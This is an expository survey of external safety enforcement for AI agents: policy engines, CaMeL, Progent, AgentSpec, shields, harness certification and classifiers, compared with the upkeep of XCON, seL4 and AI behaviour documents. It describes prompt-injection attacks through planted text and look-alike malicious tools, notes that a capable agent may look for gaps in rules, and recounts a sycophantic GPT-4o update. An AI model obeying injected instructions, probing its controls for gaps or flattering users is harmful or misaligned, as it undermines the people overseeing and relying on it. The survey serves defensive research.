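A policy engine enforces its rules whether or not the model follows them. An engine that checks every order would stop the hospital's agent from buying from an unapproved supplier, even if the agent had lost track of its rulebook by the hundredth order or had never received one. Since 2025, researchers have built several such systems and measured how many attacks they stop and how much legitimate work they block. The systems differ in who writes and updates the rules.

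### From proposal to action

A language model cannot operate a tool directly. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as an item, a quantity and a supplier. Other software then runs the call. A policy engine sits between the two:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. The engine looks up the rules for that tool and gathers the facts they refer to, such as the current stock.
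3. The engine allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.
4. If the call goes ahead, its result goes back to the model. If not, the model usually receives an explanation and can try something else.

The hospital's rule 4, on controlled drugs, might look like this:

```
before place_order(item, quantity, supplier):
    if item is on the controlled-drug list
       and no pharmacist has approved this order:
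        hold the order and ask a pharmacist
    otherwise:
        go on to the next rule
```

The rule doesn't mention the model, so the hospital can replace the model without editing the rule. But a new tool may require an edit. If the hospital adds the tool for lending stock, rule 4 won't apply when an agent lends morphine to another hospital, because the agent hasn't ordered anything. If the engine blocks by default, nobody can use the tool until someone writes a permission for it, and that person has to decide whether a pharmacist should approve loans too. Extending the rule to cover loans takes minutes, because a loan also has an "item" field that the rule can check.

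The contract-signing tool is harder to cover. Its argument is a document, and a promise to buy a controlled drug may appear anywhere in it. The hospital could have a person read every contract, or train a classifier to look for drugs in the text. It could also replace the tool with a form that lists each item separately, so the old condition would work again.

### Separating instructions from data

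Prompt injection is possible because an ordinary agent reads its user's instructions and other people's text in the same conversation. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads outside text and extracts values from it, such as a price, but cannot call tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source, and checks the labels against a written policy before each tool call.

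Suppose a buyer asks for the cheapest gloves. The plan is to read three quotes, extract the prices and order from the cheapest supplier. Text in a quote might contain a false price, but it can't add an email to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the guarantee similarly, saying that untrusted data can affect which existing branch of the plan the program takes but can't create a new one.

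Debenedetti and colleagues left a formal proof for later work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give one for their own system, a small programming language for agents. They proved in Lean that untrusted data cannot influence a protected action unless the program explicitly declares that data trustworthy (an "endorsement"). The proof describes the same software that runs their agents.

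The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues later raised the figure to 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

Garby and colleagues found a much larger loss when they ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as without the checks. TypeGuard, a rival system, showed a similar drop on messaging tasks, from 15 of 21 to 8 of 21. Its designers observed that many of the tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the payment details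 have to come from that file, but a strict policy forbids the agent to make payments using details from an untrusted file.

Endorsement recovers much of the lost work. The agent that Garby and colleagues built completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. But the planning model decides what to endorse, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops it from endorsing too much. They limit the risk by having the planner endorse before it sees any untrusted data. The proof still holds, but it covers less whenever the planner endorses something.

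They also found that much of the protection needs no detailed rules. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack required a tool that a sensible plan for the task would never use, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat it. Detailed policies mattered mainly in the other 47. A hospital that adopted this design would get much of the benefit however many tools it had, but would have to write policies to get the rest.

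Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that those policies are a burden. TechSpot reported that developers have to write and manage them, and that frequent requests for confirmation could frustrate users. In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy, written as a Python function. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally. They suggest shared rule modules, and full checks only for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the organisation, such as payments.

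Even researchers have avoided writing the policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested CaMeL agents without any policies, because any choice among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary and the results would have depended on it. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because its interpreter and its policies, written for a particular benchmark, did not carry over to another. A hospital would have to write most of its own policies.

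CaMeL also applies its policies to one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that these policies provide no natural way to state a requirement about a whole run, particularly that something must eventually happen. An example is "return every recalled drug", which no single call can violate.

### Rules that people write

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is closer to a conventional rulebook. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the bank transfer example, the trigger is the agent's attempt to send money, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. Other rules stop the agent, substitute a prepared action or make the model reconsider. The software always applies the enforcement when the check is true, but people have to write a check that identifies the danger correctly.

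The rules worked well in tests on a robot agent that does household tasks. The tests included ten categories of dangerous requests, such as requests that would break something. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the requests in a category. With 12 rules, it carried out none in any category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. Each check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents typically ran for 10 to 25 seconds.

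Wang and colleagues also wrote 25 rules for a coding agent and tested them on 750 risky requests. They treat the ratio of 30 requests per rule as a sign that the rules generalise. But the test set has 25 categories with exactly 30 requests in each, so the ratio mostly reflects the test set's design.

A better example is a single robot rule that prevented 96 accidents with liquids. It stops the robot from pouring unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rule can stay the same in any house, but someone has to extend the list for every new kind of object that needs watering. The hospital's rule 4 also depends on its list of controlled drugs. Counting rules therefore understates upkeep when much of the knowledge is in the lists.

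Rules that refer decisions to a person also create work. In the coding tests, 333 programs triggered a rule, and the researchers who reviewed them judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. These tests used only requests that were meant to be risky, so the share of false alarms could be much higher among a hospital's ordinary orders.

Wang and colleagues then had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write the rules. For the coding agent, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and its rules caught 87% of the rest. About 96% of the robot actions that o1's rules stopped were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous actions. (*AgentSpec* also gives 96% as the share of dangerous cases caught, which contradicts the 71%.) For a self-driving car, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, while human-written rules prevented them in all eight.

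Some of the faulty rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad. When the requirement was simply to avoid unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring. Its rule for avoiding collisions made the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. A newer model would probably write better rules, but vague requirements would remain a problem because they don't fully specify what people mean.

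### Policies that a model writes for each task

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a single policy for all tasks must either permit too much or prevent useful work. An agent that has to email an update needs permission to send email, while one that only summarises the inbox does not. Since nobody can write a policy for every request by hand, Progent has a language model write one from the user's instructions and revise it as the agent learns more.

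Suppose a buyer asks the hospital's agent to order a particular brand of gloves. The first policy lets the agent search the catalogue and place one order for gloves. Once the search has found the product code, the policy model narrows the permission to that code. Text on a supplier's page might then cause the policy model to propose permission to email the supplier. An ordinary program uses a solver, software that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If so, the change needs approval. Changes that only narrow the policy take effect automatically.

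This guarantees that the agent never gains a permission without approval, but not that the first policy was right or that the approver is careful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly notes that Progent's guarantees depend on its hand-written rules being correct and complete.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, the system automatically approved every request for more permissions to imitate a careless user. The first policy, without any later changes, reduced the share to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

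Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, but the number of approvals grows with the agent's workload. At that rate, a hospital whose agent made 1,000 policy changes a day would have 60 to review.

Progent did somewhat worse on a second benchmark, where successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The policy model had the tools' descriptions but no information about who had made them. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero.

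Other systems adapt their checks over time. *AgentGuardian* (2026) notes that one of them, AGrail, learns safety checks and carries them from task to task but gives people no policy to read. Learning the checks reduces the work of writing rules but loses the transparency of an explicitly designed policy.

### Shields computed from a model of the environment

People can also describe how the environment behaves and let an algorithm work out the limits. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The resulting component, which they called a shield, either offers the learner only safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

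The algorithm works backwards from what must not happen. Suppose the hospital must not run out of a drug, the wards use at most one crate a day, and an order arrives two days after the agent places it. With one crate left and nothing on order, the hospital is already unsafe, because a new order would arrive a day too late. With two crates left, it is safe only if the agent orders today. With three, the agent can wait another day. The shield therefore forbids waiting when two crates are left and nothing is on order. Nobody had to write that limit, and the algorithm would recalculate it if deliveries became slower.

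The calculation has to cover every state of the environment. If the hospital tracks each drug's stock from 0 to 10 crates, one drug has 11 stock levels, two drugs have 121 combinations, and ten have about 26 billion. This state explosion also limits other kinds of verification. Computing a separate shield for each drug reduces the total to 110 levels, and this works as long as the drugs don't affect one another. But they all share the weekly limit of $40,000, so ten shields could each require an order in the same week and together exceed the budget.

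Bettina Könighofer and colleagues later developed online shields, which work while the system is running and analyse only the situations it could reach in the next few steps. This makes much larger environments manageable, but the analysis may miss dangers beyond those steps. In 2023 Steven Carr and colleagues extended shields to systems that can observe only part of their surroundings.

A shield's guarantee, like the other proofs about the hospital's drug stock, depends on the model of the environment. Shields are easiest to use where engineers can describe the environment completely, as in a game or a simple machine. They are harder to use for an agent with email, because its environment includes everyone who might reply.

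### What the enforcement software has to know

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, apply the same backward calculation to agents built on language models. They call the software between the model and its tools a harness and ask what it must be able to observe before anyone can certify it as safe.

Suppose the agent proposes to reorder a critical drug that it ordered yesterday. The harness has a record of that order but not of whether the supplier has since cancelled it. Rule 7 forbids a second order if the first is still on its way, but rule 6 may require one if the first was cancelled. Rewording the rules won't help, because allowing the order is wrong in one case and blocking it is wrong in the other. The harness needs a record of cancellations, or the power to hold the order and query the supplier while there is still enough stock.

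Zhong and Zhu prove a general version for a harness that decides from its current observation and the agent's proposal. Such a harness can keep the system safe only if, for every possible combination of observation and proposal, at least one response is safe in every situation where that combination could occur. The proposal can help narrow down the situation, because an agent may propose some actions only in certain situations. They also tested harnesses with real models and found the predicted failures when they removed information or restricted the available responses.

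A second result concerns the designers' assumptions about the model. They can describe which proposals it might make after each history of events, or they can list everything it might ever propose in a given state. The list is simpler and omits nothing, but the harness must then handle combinations of history and proposal that never occur. Zhong and Zhu construct a case with only two histories and two proposals in which using the list makes it impossible to certify any state as safe.

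A guarantee based on what the old model would propose may stop holding when a new model proposes something else. A guarantee that holds whatever the model proposes avoids this problem, but it may be impossible to obtain without better records or more ways to intervene.

This guarantee, like a shield's, covers only what the engineers modelled. A harness could stay safe by stalling forever, so Zhong and Zhu also define a separate certificate for finishing a task within a fixed number of steps.

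### Written categories and trained classifiers

A rule can check an item code or a price, but it can't easily check whether a paragraph gives dangerous advice. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, combine written and learned parts to deal with this problem. People list the permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. A language model uses the list to generate many example texts, and Anthropic trains classifiers on these examples to screen what users send and what the model answers.

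To change a category, developers edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This is much faster than collecting examples by hand, but the edit has no effect until training finishes, and the developers then have to test what it did. By contrast, an edit to the hospital's rule 4 takes effect at once and changes only what the new condition implies.

According to Anthropic, the first version increased the share of real traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), greatly reduced both within a year. It screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Anthropic reported that this system used a fortieth of the compute of its own baseline, a single classifier that read whole exchanges.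 The reported refusal rate was 0.05%, or 500 refusals in a million exchanges, compared with 3,800 extra refusals at the earlier rate.

Classifiers don't always transfer well to new settings. Shi and colleagues tried three detectors of planted instructions on AgentDojo and found that they raised many false alarms and missed many attacks. Such detectors may still do well on data like those used to train them. A hospital using a classifier to find drugs in contracts would need to test it on its own contracts, and again when suppliers changed their wording.

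### Do the rules track permissions or intelligence?

The main argument that external enforcement can scale is that its rules depend on the agent's tools and permissions rather than on the model's intelligence. If this is right, a hospital would need to revise its rules when it gives its agent a new tool, but not when it installs a better model.

Some of the experiments support this. Shi and colleagues kept the model that wrote Progent's policies fixed and changed the model inside the agent. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in every case, including from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks. Garby and colleagues' agent was almost equally secure with three models. But all these attacks came from outsiders who planted text for the agent to read. The experiments did not test whether a more capable agent would find gaps in the rules while trying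 to do its job.

The claim is strongest for access and spending. An agent without access to patient records can't read them through the gateway, however capable it is, and a weekly spending limit of $40,000 is the same for every model. These limits work because the engine can count or look up everything it needs to enforce them, but they still depend on people setting them correctly.

The claim fails where harm depends on what something means. When a user tells an agent to pay a bill, the engine can trace the account number to a file but can't determine whether the bill is genuine. Garby and colleagues found that four independently designed systems had trouble with a few cases of this general kind, which they describe as the semantic limit of defences that track the source of data. *Progent* excludes two related problems from its scope. One is misleading text that persuades an agent to prefer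 one permitted product over another. The other is harmful text that involves no tool call, such as wrong advice to a nurse.

Context causes similar difficulties. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that adjusts drug doses automatically may be unacceptable in a hospital but acceptable in a research laboratory. The tool and the permission are the same in both places, so the rule has to specify the setting. Someone can add this once they know it matters. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that fixed policies suit conventional automation, whose behaviour designers can list in advance, but not agents that choose their own steps. This objection applies only partly to a policy engine, which needs a list of permitted actions rather than a list of everything the agent might do. They also argue that controlling one agent gives little indication of how 200 will interact,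 a problem that a policy engine doesn't solve.

A more intelligent agent can also do more with the same permission, as the split glove order showed. After a block, Progent's standard message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. This is useful when the agent has made a mistake and there is a legitimate alternative, but it also encourages a capable agent to look for any gap in the rule.

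The breadth of the tools matters too. An ordering tool with fields for item, price and supplier permits roughly the same actions for any model, while a tool that runs code or sends free text permits whatever the model can write, which expands as the model improves. Screen control is an extreme case because a click specifies only a position on the screen, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet handle agents that work this way. The hospital could keep its rules independent of the model by giving the agent 40 narrow tools with well-defined fields, but somebody would have to build them, and the agent could do only what their designers had included.

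## Upkeep records of large rule bases, verified software and AI behaviour documents

Even if the hospital built 40 narrow tools and wrote good rules for each, somebody would have to keep editing the rules as suppliers merged and the catalogue changed. An experiment that lasts a few hours can't measure that work. Organisations that maintained large sets of rules or proofs for years provide better evidence, although most of their systems had nothing to do with AI safety.

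### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers choose the components of each machine, so most orders were one of a kind. Many lacked a necessary part or combined parts that would not work together. DEC had tried several times to automate checking orders with conventional programs and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem. His rule-based program, first called R1 and later XCON, corrected each order and drew a plan of where the parts went.

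McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that the prototype took three person-months and had 250 rules. By April 1979 it could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules. Special situations had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

Six experts then examined XCON's output for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these involved a finer level of detail than human configurers worked out. DEC began using XCON in January 1980.

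DEC's engineers then had to learn to maintain a program written in a language none of them knew. Polit, who worked at DEC, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that this took them about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon. The company later trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system.

The rule counts below come from McDermott, Polit and Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, and from *Configuring the Computer System*, University of Auckland course notes that draw on Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989).

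| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---:|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| About 1981 | 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| About 1987 | 6,200 |
| September 1988 | 10,129 |

By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders, with an accuracy of 95% to 98%. If that rate held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained an error. This was still a great success for a computer maker, and DEC put the savings at about $40 million a year by the end of the decade. An error usually meant a delay or a cable that DEC had to supply for free, but the same accuracy would be poor for a rule that keeps patient data private.

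XCON's rule base grew much more slowly than the product range it covered. In 1979 XCON covered 420 components, and when it had 6,200 rules, it drew on a database of about 20,000 parts. The number of parts had risen about 48-fold, while the number of rules had risen about eightfold. Twenty thousand parts form about 200 million pairs, so the designers evidently found rules that each covered a great many combinations.

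Much of the remaining knowledge was in the database, which also needed upkeep. Each component had eight to ten pieces of information, and completing the first 420 entries took about three person-months. At that rate, 20,000 entries would take about 12 person-years.

About half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, which is 3,100 changes, or about 12 every working day. Most of this probably reflected changes in DEC's products rather than mistakes in the rules. AT&T built a similar program for telephone equipment, and Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, found that the rate of change for some of AT&T's products approached DEC's 40% to 50%. They also pointed out that maintainers can't choose when the changes come. A hospital would be in the same position whenever a supplier changed its contracts.

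### Why one new rule disturbs old ones

DEC could have kept up with 12 changes a day more easily if each had affected only one rule. XCON's language, OPS, made that hard to ensure. On each cycle, the program compares every rule with its current description of the machine and applies one whose conditions are met. This changes the description, so different rules may apply on the next cycle. If one applicable rule uses all the facts that another uses plus others, OPS selects the one that uses more, on the assumption that its author meant it for a special case.

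Suppose the hospital wrote its purchasing routine this way. When an item runs low, an old rule orders the usual quantity and adds the item to a daily report for the wards. Someone then adds a rule that orders double the quantity when an item is running low and on sale. The new rule runs first because it has more conditions. Once it places the order, the item no longer counts as running low, so the old rule never applies. The new rule works as its author intended, but discounted items no longer appear in the wards' report, even though nobody changed the old rule.

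Real rules were much longer. The University of Auckland notes print one with 14 conditions and 5 actions, which decides whether a type of disk drive can go in a particular cabinet. Some of the conditions describe the hardware, but others only control when the rule can apply. One prevents it from applying until every drive on a different connection is in place, and another until a different kind of cabinet has no disk space left. If an engineer added a new rule that kept a space free in that other cabinet, this rule would never apply.

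XCON's developers found it increasingly hard to make rules apply in the right order, partly because earlier developers had forced the order with various tricks over the years. Some rules also covered more than one situation, and Neumann reports that developers who changed such a rule could not be sure of its original purpose.

DEC responded with a new language called RIME and began rewriting XCON in it. RIME groups rules by subtask and gives each group a standard procedure, such as proposing several options, eliminating the unsuitable ones, applying one and reviewing the result. Developers can therefore state the order of work once for each group instead of leaving it implicit in each rule's conditions. Templates also limit the forms a rule can take. The rule count kept rising after the redesign began, but that is weak evidence of whether RIME worked, because RIME was meant to make each change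 easier. Hours of work per change, before and after, would be a much better measure.

### Two designs that kept changes local

AT&T's engineers avoided the problem of sequence by writing down facts about the equipment instead of steps for assembling it. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots for two kinds of circuit board. The rule is that the number of boards of the first kind can't exceed seven minus the number of the second. This holds whatever the program did before, and the program can use the rule both to generate a purchase order and to check one that a customer has written by hand.

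The software checked for contradictions whenever somebody changed the rules, and product experts could read the rules with a little help. Its designers left out "or" and "not" as general operations to keep this checking fast. Wright and colleagues say this caused no major problems for their products, but a language without negation would be awkward for safety rules because so many of them are prohibitions. Wright and colleagues were describing their own system, and they don't give a figure for the hours it saved.

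A method called ripple-down rules never edits an old rule. According to Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, it arose because medium and large rule bases were difficult to maintain. When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, an expert adds an exception. The program attaches the exception to the rule that caused the error, considers it only after that rule has applied, and stores the case that prompted it. If a later exception would give a stored case the wrong answer, the expert must add a condition that distinguishes the new case from the stored one.

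In the hospital, a program might recommend an urgent saline order on a day when a delivery is waiting to be unpacked. The pharmacist would add the exception "unless a delivery arrived today". That exception could not affect glove orders, because the program would never reach it from the glove rule.

An Australian system called PEIRS used this method to interpret laboratory results and stayed in routine use for four years. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues report in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* that an expert with no programming support added about 2,400 rules at roughly three minutes each, a total of about 120 hours. The time needed to add a rule stayed nearly constant as the system grew. They say that new rules in conventional rule bases invariably affected what the system already did.

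PEIRS is good evidence against the idea that upkeep must get harder with size. But it covered only about a quarter of chemical pathology and had the simpler task of giving one interpretation per case. A later version, which can give several conclusions at once, has to compare a new rule with many more stored cases. But even when as many as 600 cases could reach a new rule, the expert usually had to look at only two or three.

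The method also relies on someone noticing each mistake. That works for a misread blood test if a pathologist reviews the report before a doctor acts on it. But an exception added after an agent has emailed a patient's records to a supplier would come too late, so the hospital would need to find that problem in a simulation first.

All these systems worked well enough for somebody to keep them running and write about them, so the average rule-based system of the period probably did worse. Neumann noted in 1988 that the number of systems in development was rising much faster than the number in use. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its system as one of very few that had ever entered operation. Nobody kept comparable records of the projects that stopped at the prototype, so it is hard to tell how many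 failed because of upkeep and how many because the program was never useful.

### Cyc

Cyc was the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 because he thought AI programs failed for lack of ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that dead people stay dead. In 1986 he estimated the job would take about 250,000 rules. By the time of Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc had about 30 million assertions, 120 times the estimate, and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

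Cycorp, the company that took over the project, found paying customers for particular applications. Lenat had expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough knowledge, but it never became able to. Language models later acquired much of the same everyday knowledge from text, though less reliably. Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining the two approaches in 2023, the year Lenat died.

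This is strong evidence that people badly underestimate how much they would have to write to describe ordinary life. It is relevant to any safety specification that tries to define harm in general, but much less so to a purchasing agent's 10 rules, since the hospital's policy engine can cap an order at $5,000 without a definition of death.

### The cost of proving seL4 correct

Rule bases like XCON have no guarantee of correctness, so their maintainers can change a rule and hope that testing reveals any damage. After a change to verified software, maintainers must also repair its correctness proof. The best-documented example is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor).

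In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the kernel's C code did what a formal specification required. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on reusable tools and methods. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for another similar kernel to take about 6 person-years.

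Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. But the original proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and boot code were correct.

The effort a later change required depended on how many other parts of the proof it touched. One new operation, which only combined several existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Verifying the addition of interrupts and a new way of managing memory took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the effort spent on the proof up to that point.

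A third change gave each program that receives a message a permission to reply that it can use only once. This affected less than 5% of the code. But the proof relied on invariants about how the kernel created and deleted permissions, and the new feature did both in the middle of sending a message. Some of the invariants were no longer true, so the team had to change them and prove the new versions for the whole kernel. This took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

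XCON and seL4 therefore had a similar problem, even though one consisted of loose rules and the other of a rigorous proof. A change took little work unless other parts relied on what it altered. With seL4, the proof checker exposed every broken assumption before anyone used the new kernel, whereas XCON's developers might learn of one from a customer. Verification also almost eliminated the need to repair ordinary programming errors in the verified code.

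### How proofs grow with the statements they prove

Daniel Matichuk and colleagues looked for a way to predict verification costs in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015). They analysed 15,018 theorems, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large projects. They measured the size of each theorem's statement by counting the concepts it used, including those inside its definitions. Proof length grew roughly with the square of that number. Earlier research had found that effort grows in proportion to proof length.

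If the proof of a safety property involving 50 concepts has 1,000 lines, a property with 100 concepts would need about 4,000 lines, and one with 500 would need about 100,000. If the designers could split the largest property into ten independent ones with 50 concepts each, the proofs would total about 10,000 lines, plus a proof that the ten properties together imply the original. This is a strong reason for the hospital to keep its spending gateway separate from its stock monitor.

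The same relation shows roughly how much cheaper proofs would help. If AI cut the cost per line by 90%, a fixed budget would cover ten times as many lines, but the statement could be only about 3.2 times as large, because 3.2 squared is about 10. The cost per line would have to fall by 99% for the same budget to cover a statement ten times as large.

These figures describe an average trend, and individual theorems may be far above or below it. The proofs also came from three projects, all written by people for one proof checker, Isabelle. The quadratic relationship may not hold for an AI model's proofs, which may be longer or use different shortcuts. Quadratic growth is still far slower than the state explosion that defeats exhaustive checking.

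### AI systems that write and repair proofs

AI models have already made some kinds of proof much less work. In *AutoVerus*, Chenyuan Yang and colleagues used language models to write proofs for programs in Rust, which many engineers use for operating systems. The models drafted each proof, improved it using general advice and then repaired it using the checker's error messages. They proved more than 90% of 150 small programs correct. In *Rango* (2025), Kyle Thompson and colleagues tested a system that proved 32% of theorems from real open-source projects, where each proof may depend on many others.

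*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, tests whether models can write both a program and a proof that it meets a given formal specification. Ordinary commercial models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny automates much of the proof, which helps explain the difference. On an older Dafny test, in which models are given the program and write only the proof, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Rates from 2025 are therefore better evidence of how quickly models improve than of what they can do now.

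By early 2026 some projects had gone beyond short exercises. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how his colleague Kim Morrison used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved, with little human guidance and no special training in proof, that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Compression was a favourable case because its specification is unusually short and obvious, but this sort of work would once have taken specialists months.

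When seL4's single-use permissions made some invariants false, the engineers had to find new ones that were true and strong enough to be useful, which is a different kind of problem from a difficult proof. Models can propose such invariants, and the checker will reject any that fail. But when a change violates the specification itself, someone has to decide whether to undo the change or give up the requirement.

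The effort of deciding what to prove may fall much more slowly. Suppose the hospital asks for a program that sorts its unpaid invoices by date, and specifies only that the dates in the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and its proof takes one line. The hospital also has to specify that the output contains every invoice exactly once. If it leaves this out, a proof checker won't detect the omission, because it only checks the program against the specification.

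*VERINA* (2025), by Zhe Ye and colleagues, measures the two skills separately on 189 programming tasks in Lean. In the first published results, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51%, but a valid proof for only 4%. Proving, then by far the weakest skill, is also the easiest for developers to train, since a checker can test every attempt immediately and reliably. Ye and colleagues could grade specifications only because they had written reference answers, which a hospital asking for something new would not have.

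So even if proof eventually takes almost no work, the hospital will still have to keep written statements in line with a changing business, much as DEC's rule developers did.

### Revisions of AI behaviour documents

Behaviour documents are the newest of these records and the most closely related to AI safety. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and a much larger one nine months later, in February 2025. The Verge put their lengths at about 10 and 63 pages. OpenAI then revised the document four times in the next ten months, in April, September, October and December 2025, and published further revisions in 2026.

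Many of these revisions extended the Model Spec to new situations. The September version added the principles for agents, the October version expanded the guidance for users who show signs of delusion or mania, and the December version added principles for users under 18. A document can therefore grow because more people use the models for more purposes, just as XCON grew partly because the product range did, or because the old text failed. The October revision could plausibly count as either, since people in distress had been using ChatGPT all along.

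One could separate the two causes by sorting the edits. An edit extends the scope if the previous version gave no answer because the product or type of user didn't exist yet. It is a correction if the previous version gave an answer that OpenAI no longer wanted. A rising share of corrections would be a bad sign for the design. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions in the Model Spec by stress-testing it, and a revision that resolves one would clearly be a correction.

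A model may also fail to follow a behaviour document that is right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Counting edits to the Spec would miss this failure, because OpenAI addressed it by changing the training and the tests.

Anthropic's documents also grew, but mainly because their form changed. Its 2023 constitution had roughly 2,700 words and consisted mostly of short principles, some adapted from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 version has about 23,000 words. Most of them explain what Anthropic wants and why, and the document contains only seven absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints.

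Besides the general trade-off between rules and judgment, Anthropic is concerned about what a model learns when it is trained to follow a rule. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, even when that doesn't help the person, Anthropic worries that the model will learn that it is the kind of assistant that protects itself before it meets people's needs. That lesson could then affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Anthropic thinks a reason that the model understands should generalise better.

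If Anthropic is right, explained principles should need fewer additions as models take on new work, and their length would matter less than the length of a rulebook. But the argument depends on how training generalises, and Anthropic warns in the constitution that parts of it may later look badly mistaken. Anthropic also supplements the constitution with more specific guidelines, so the published text is only part of what it has to maintain.

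As with the written categories behind Anthropic's classifiers, an edit to the constitution changes a model's behaviour only through training. If Anthropic rewrites a paragraph about honesty, its developers may miss an effect on a subject they didn't think to test. Most of the work of editing these documents is therefore training and testing, which word and revision counts don't measure.

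## What happened in deployed automated driving and AI agents

Automated driving has been the longest test of hand-designed safety around a learning system. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has worked on it for more than 15 years. In that time, several developers have changed their minds about which parts of the driving software people should write by hand.

Early self-driving systems were divided into modules. Sensing modules detected the cars, pedestrians and traffic lights around the vehicle, a planning module chose a path, and a control module turned the path into steering and braking. Engineers used machine learning for much of the sensing but wrote many of the planning rules by hand. A rule might make the car stop before the line at a red light. After a bad turn, engineers could look for the module and line of code responsible. But every rule relied on what other modules had detected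 or predicted, and a city street can produce far more situations than a hospital's purchasing office.

### A formula for a safe distance

One response was to leave most of the driving software unproved and prove a few limits around it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such limits at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argued that no company could establish safety by counting miles. They estimated the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and wanted machines to be 1,000 times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean starting again.

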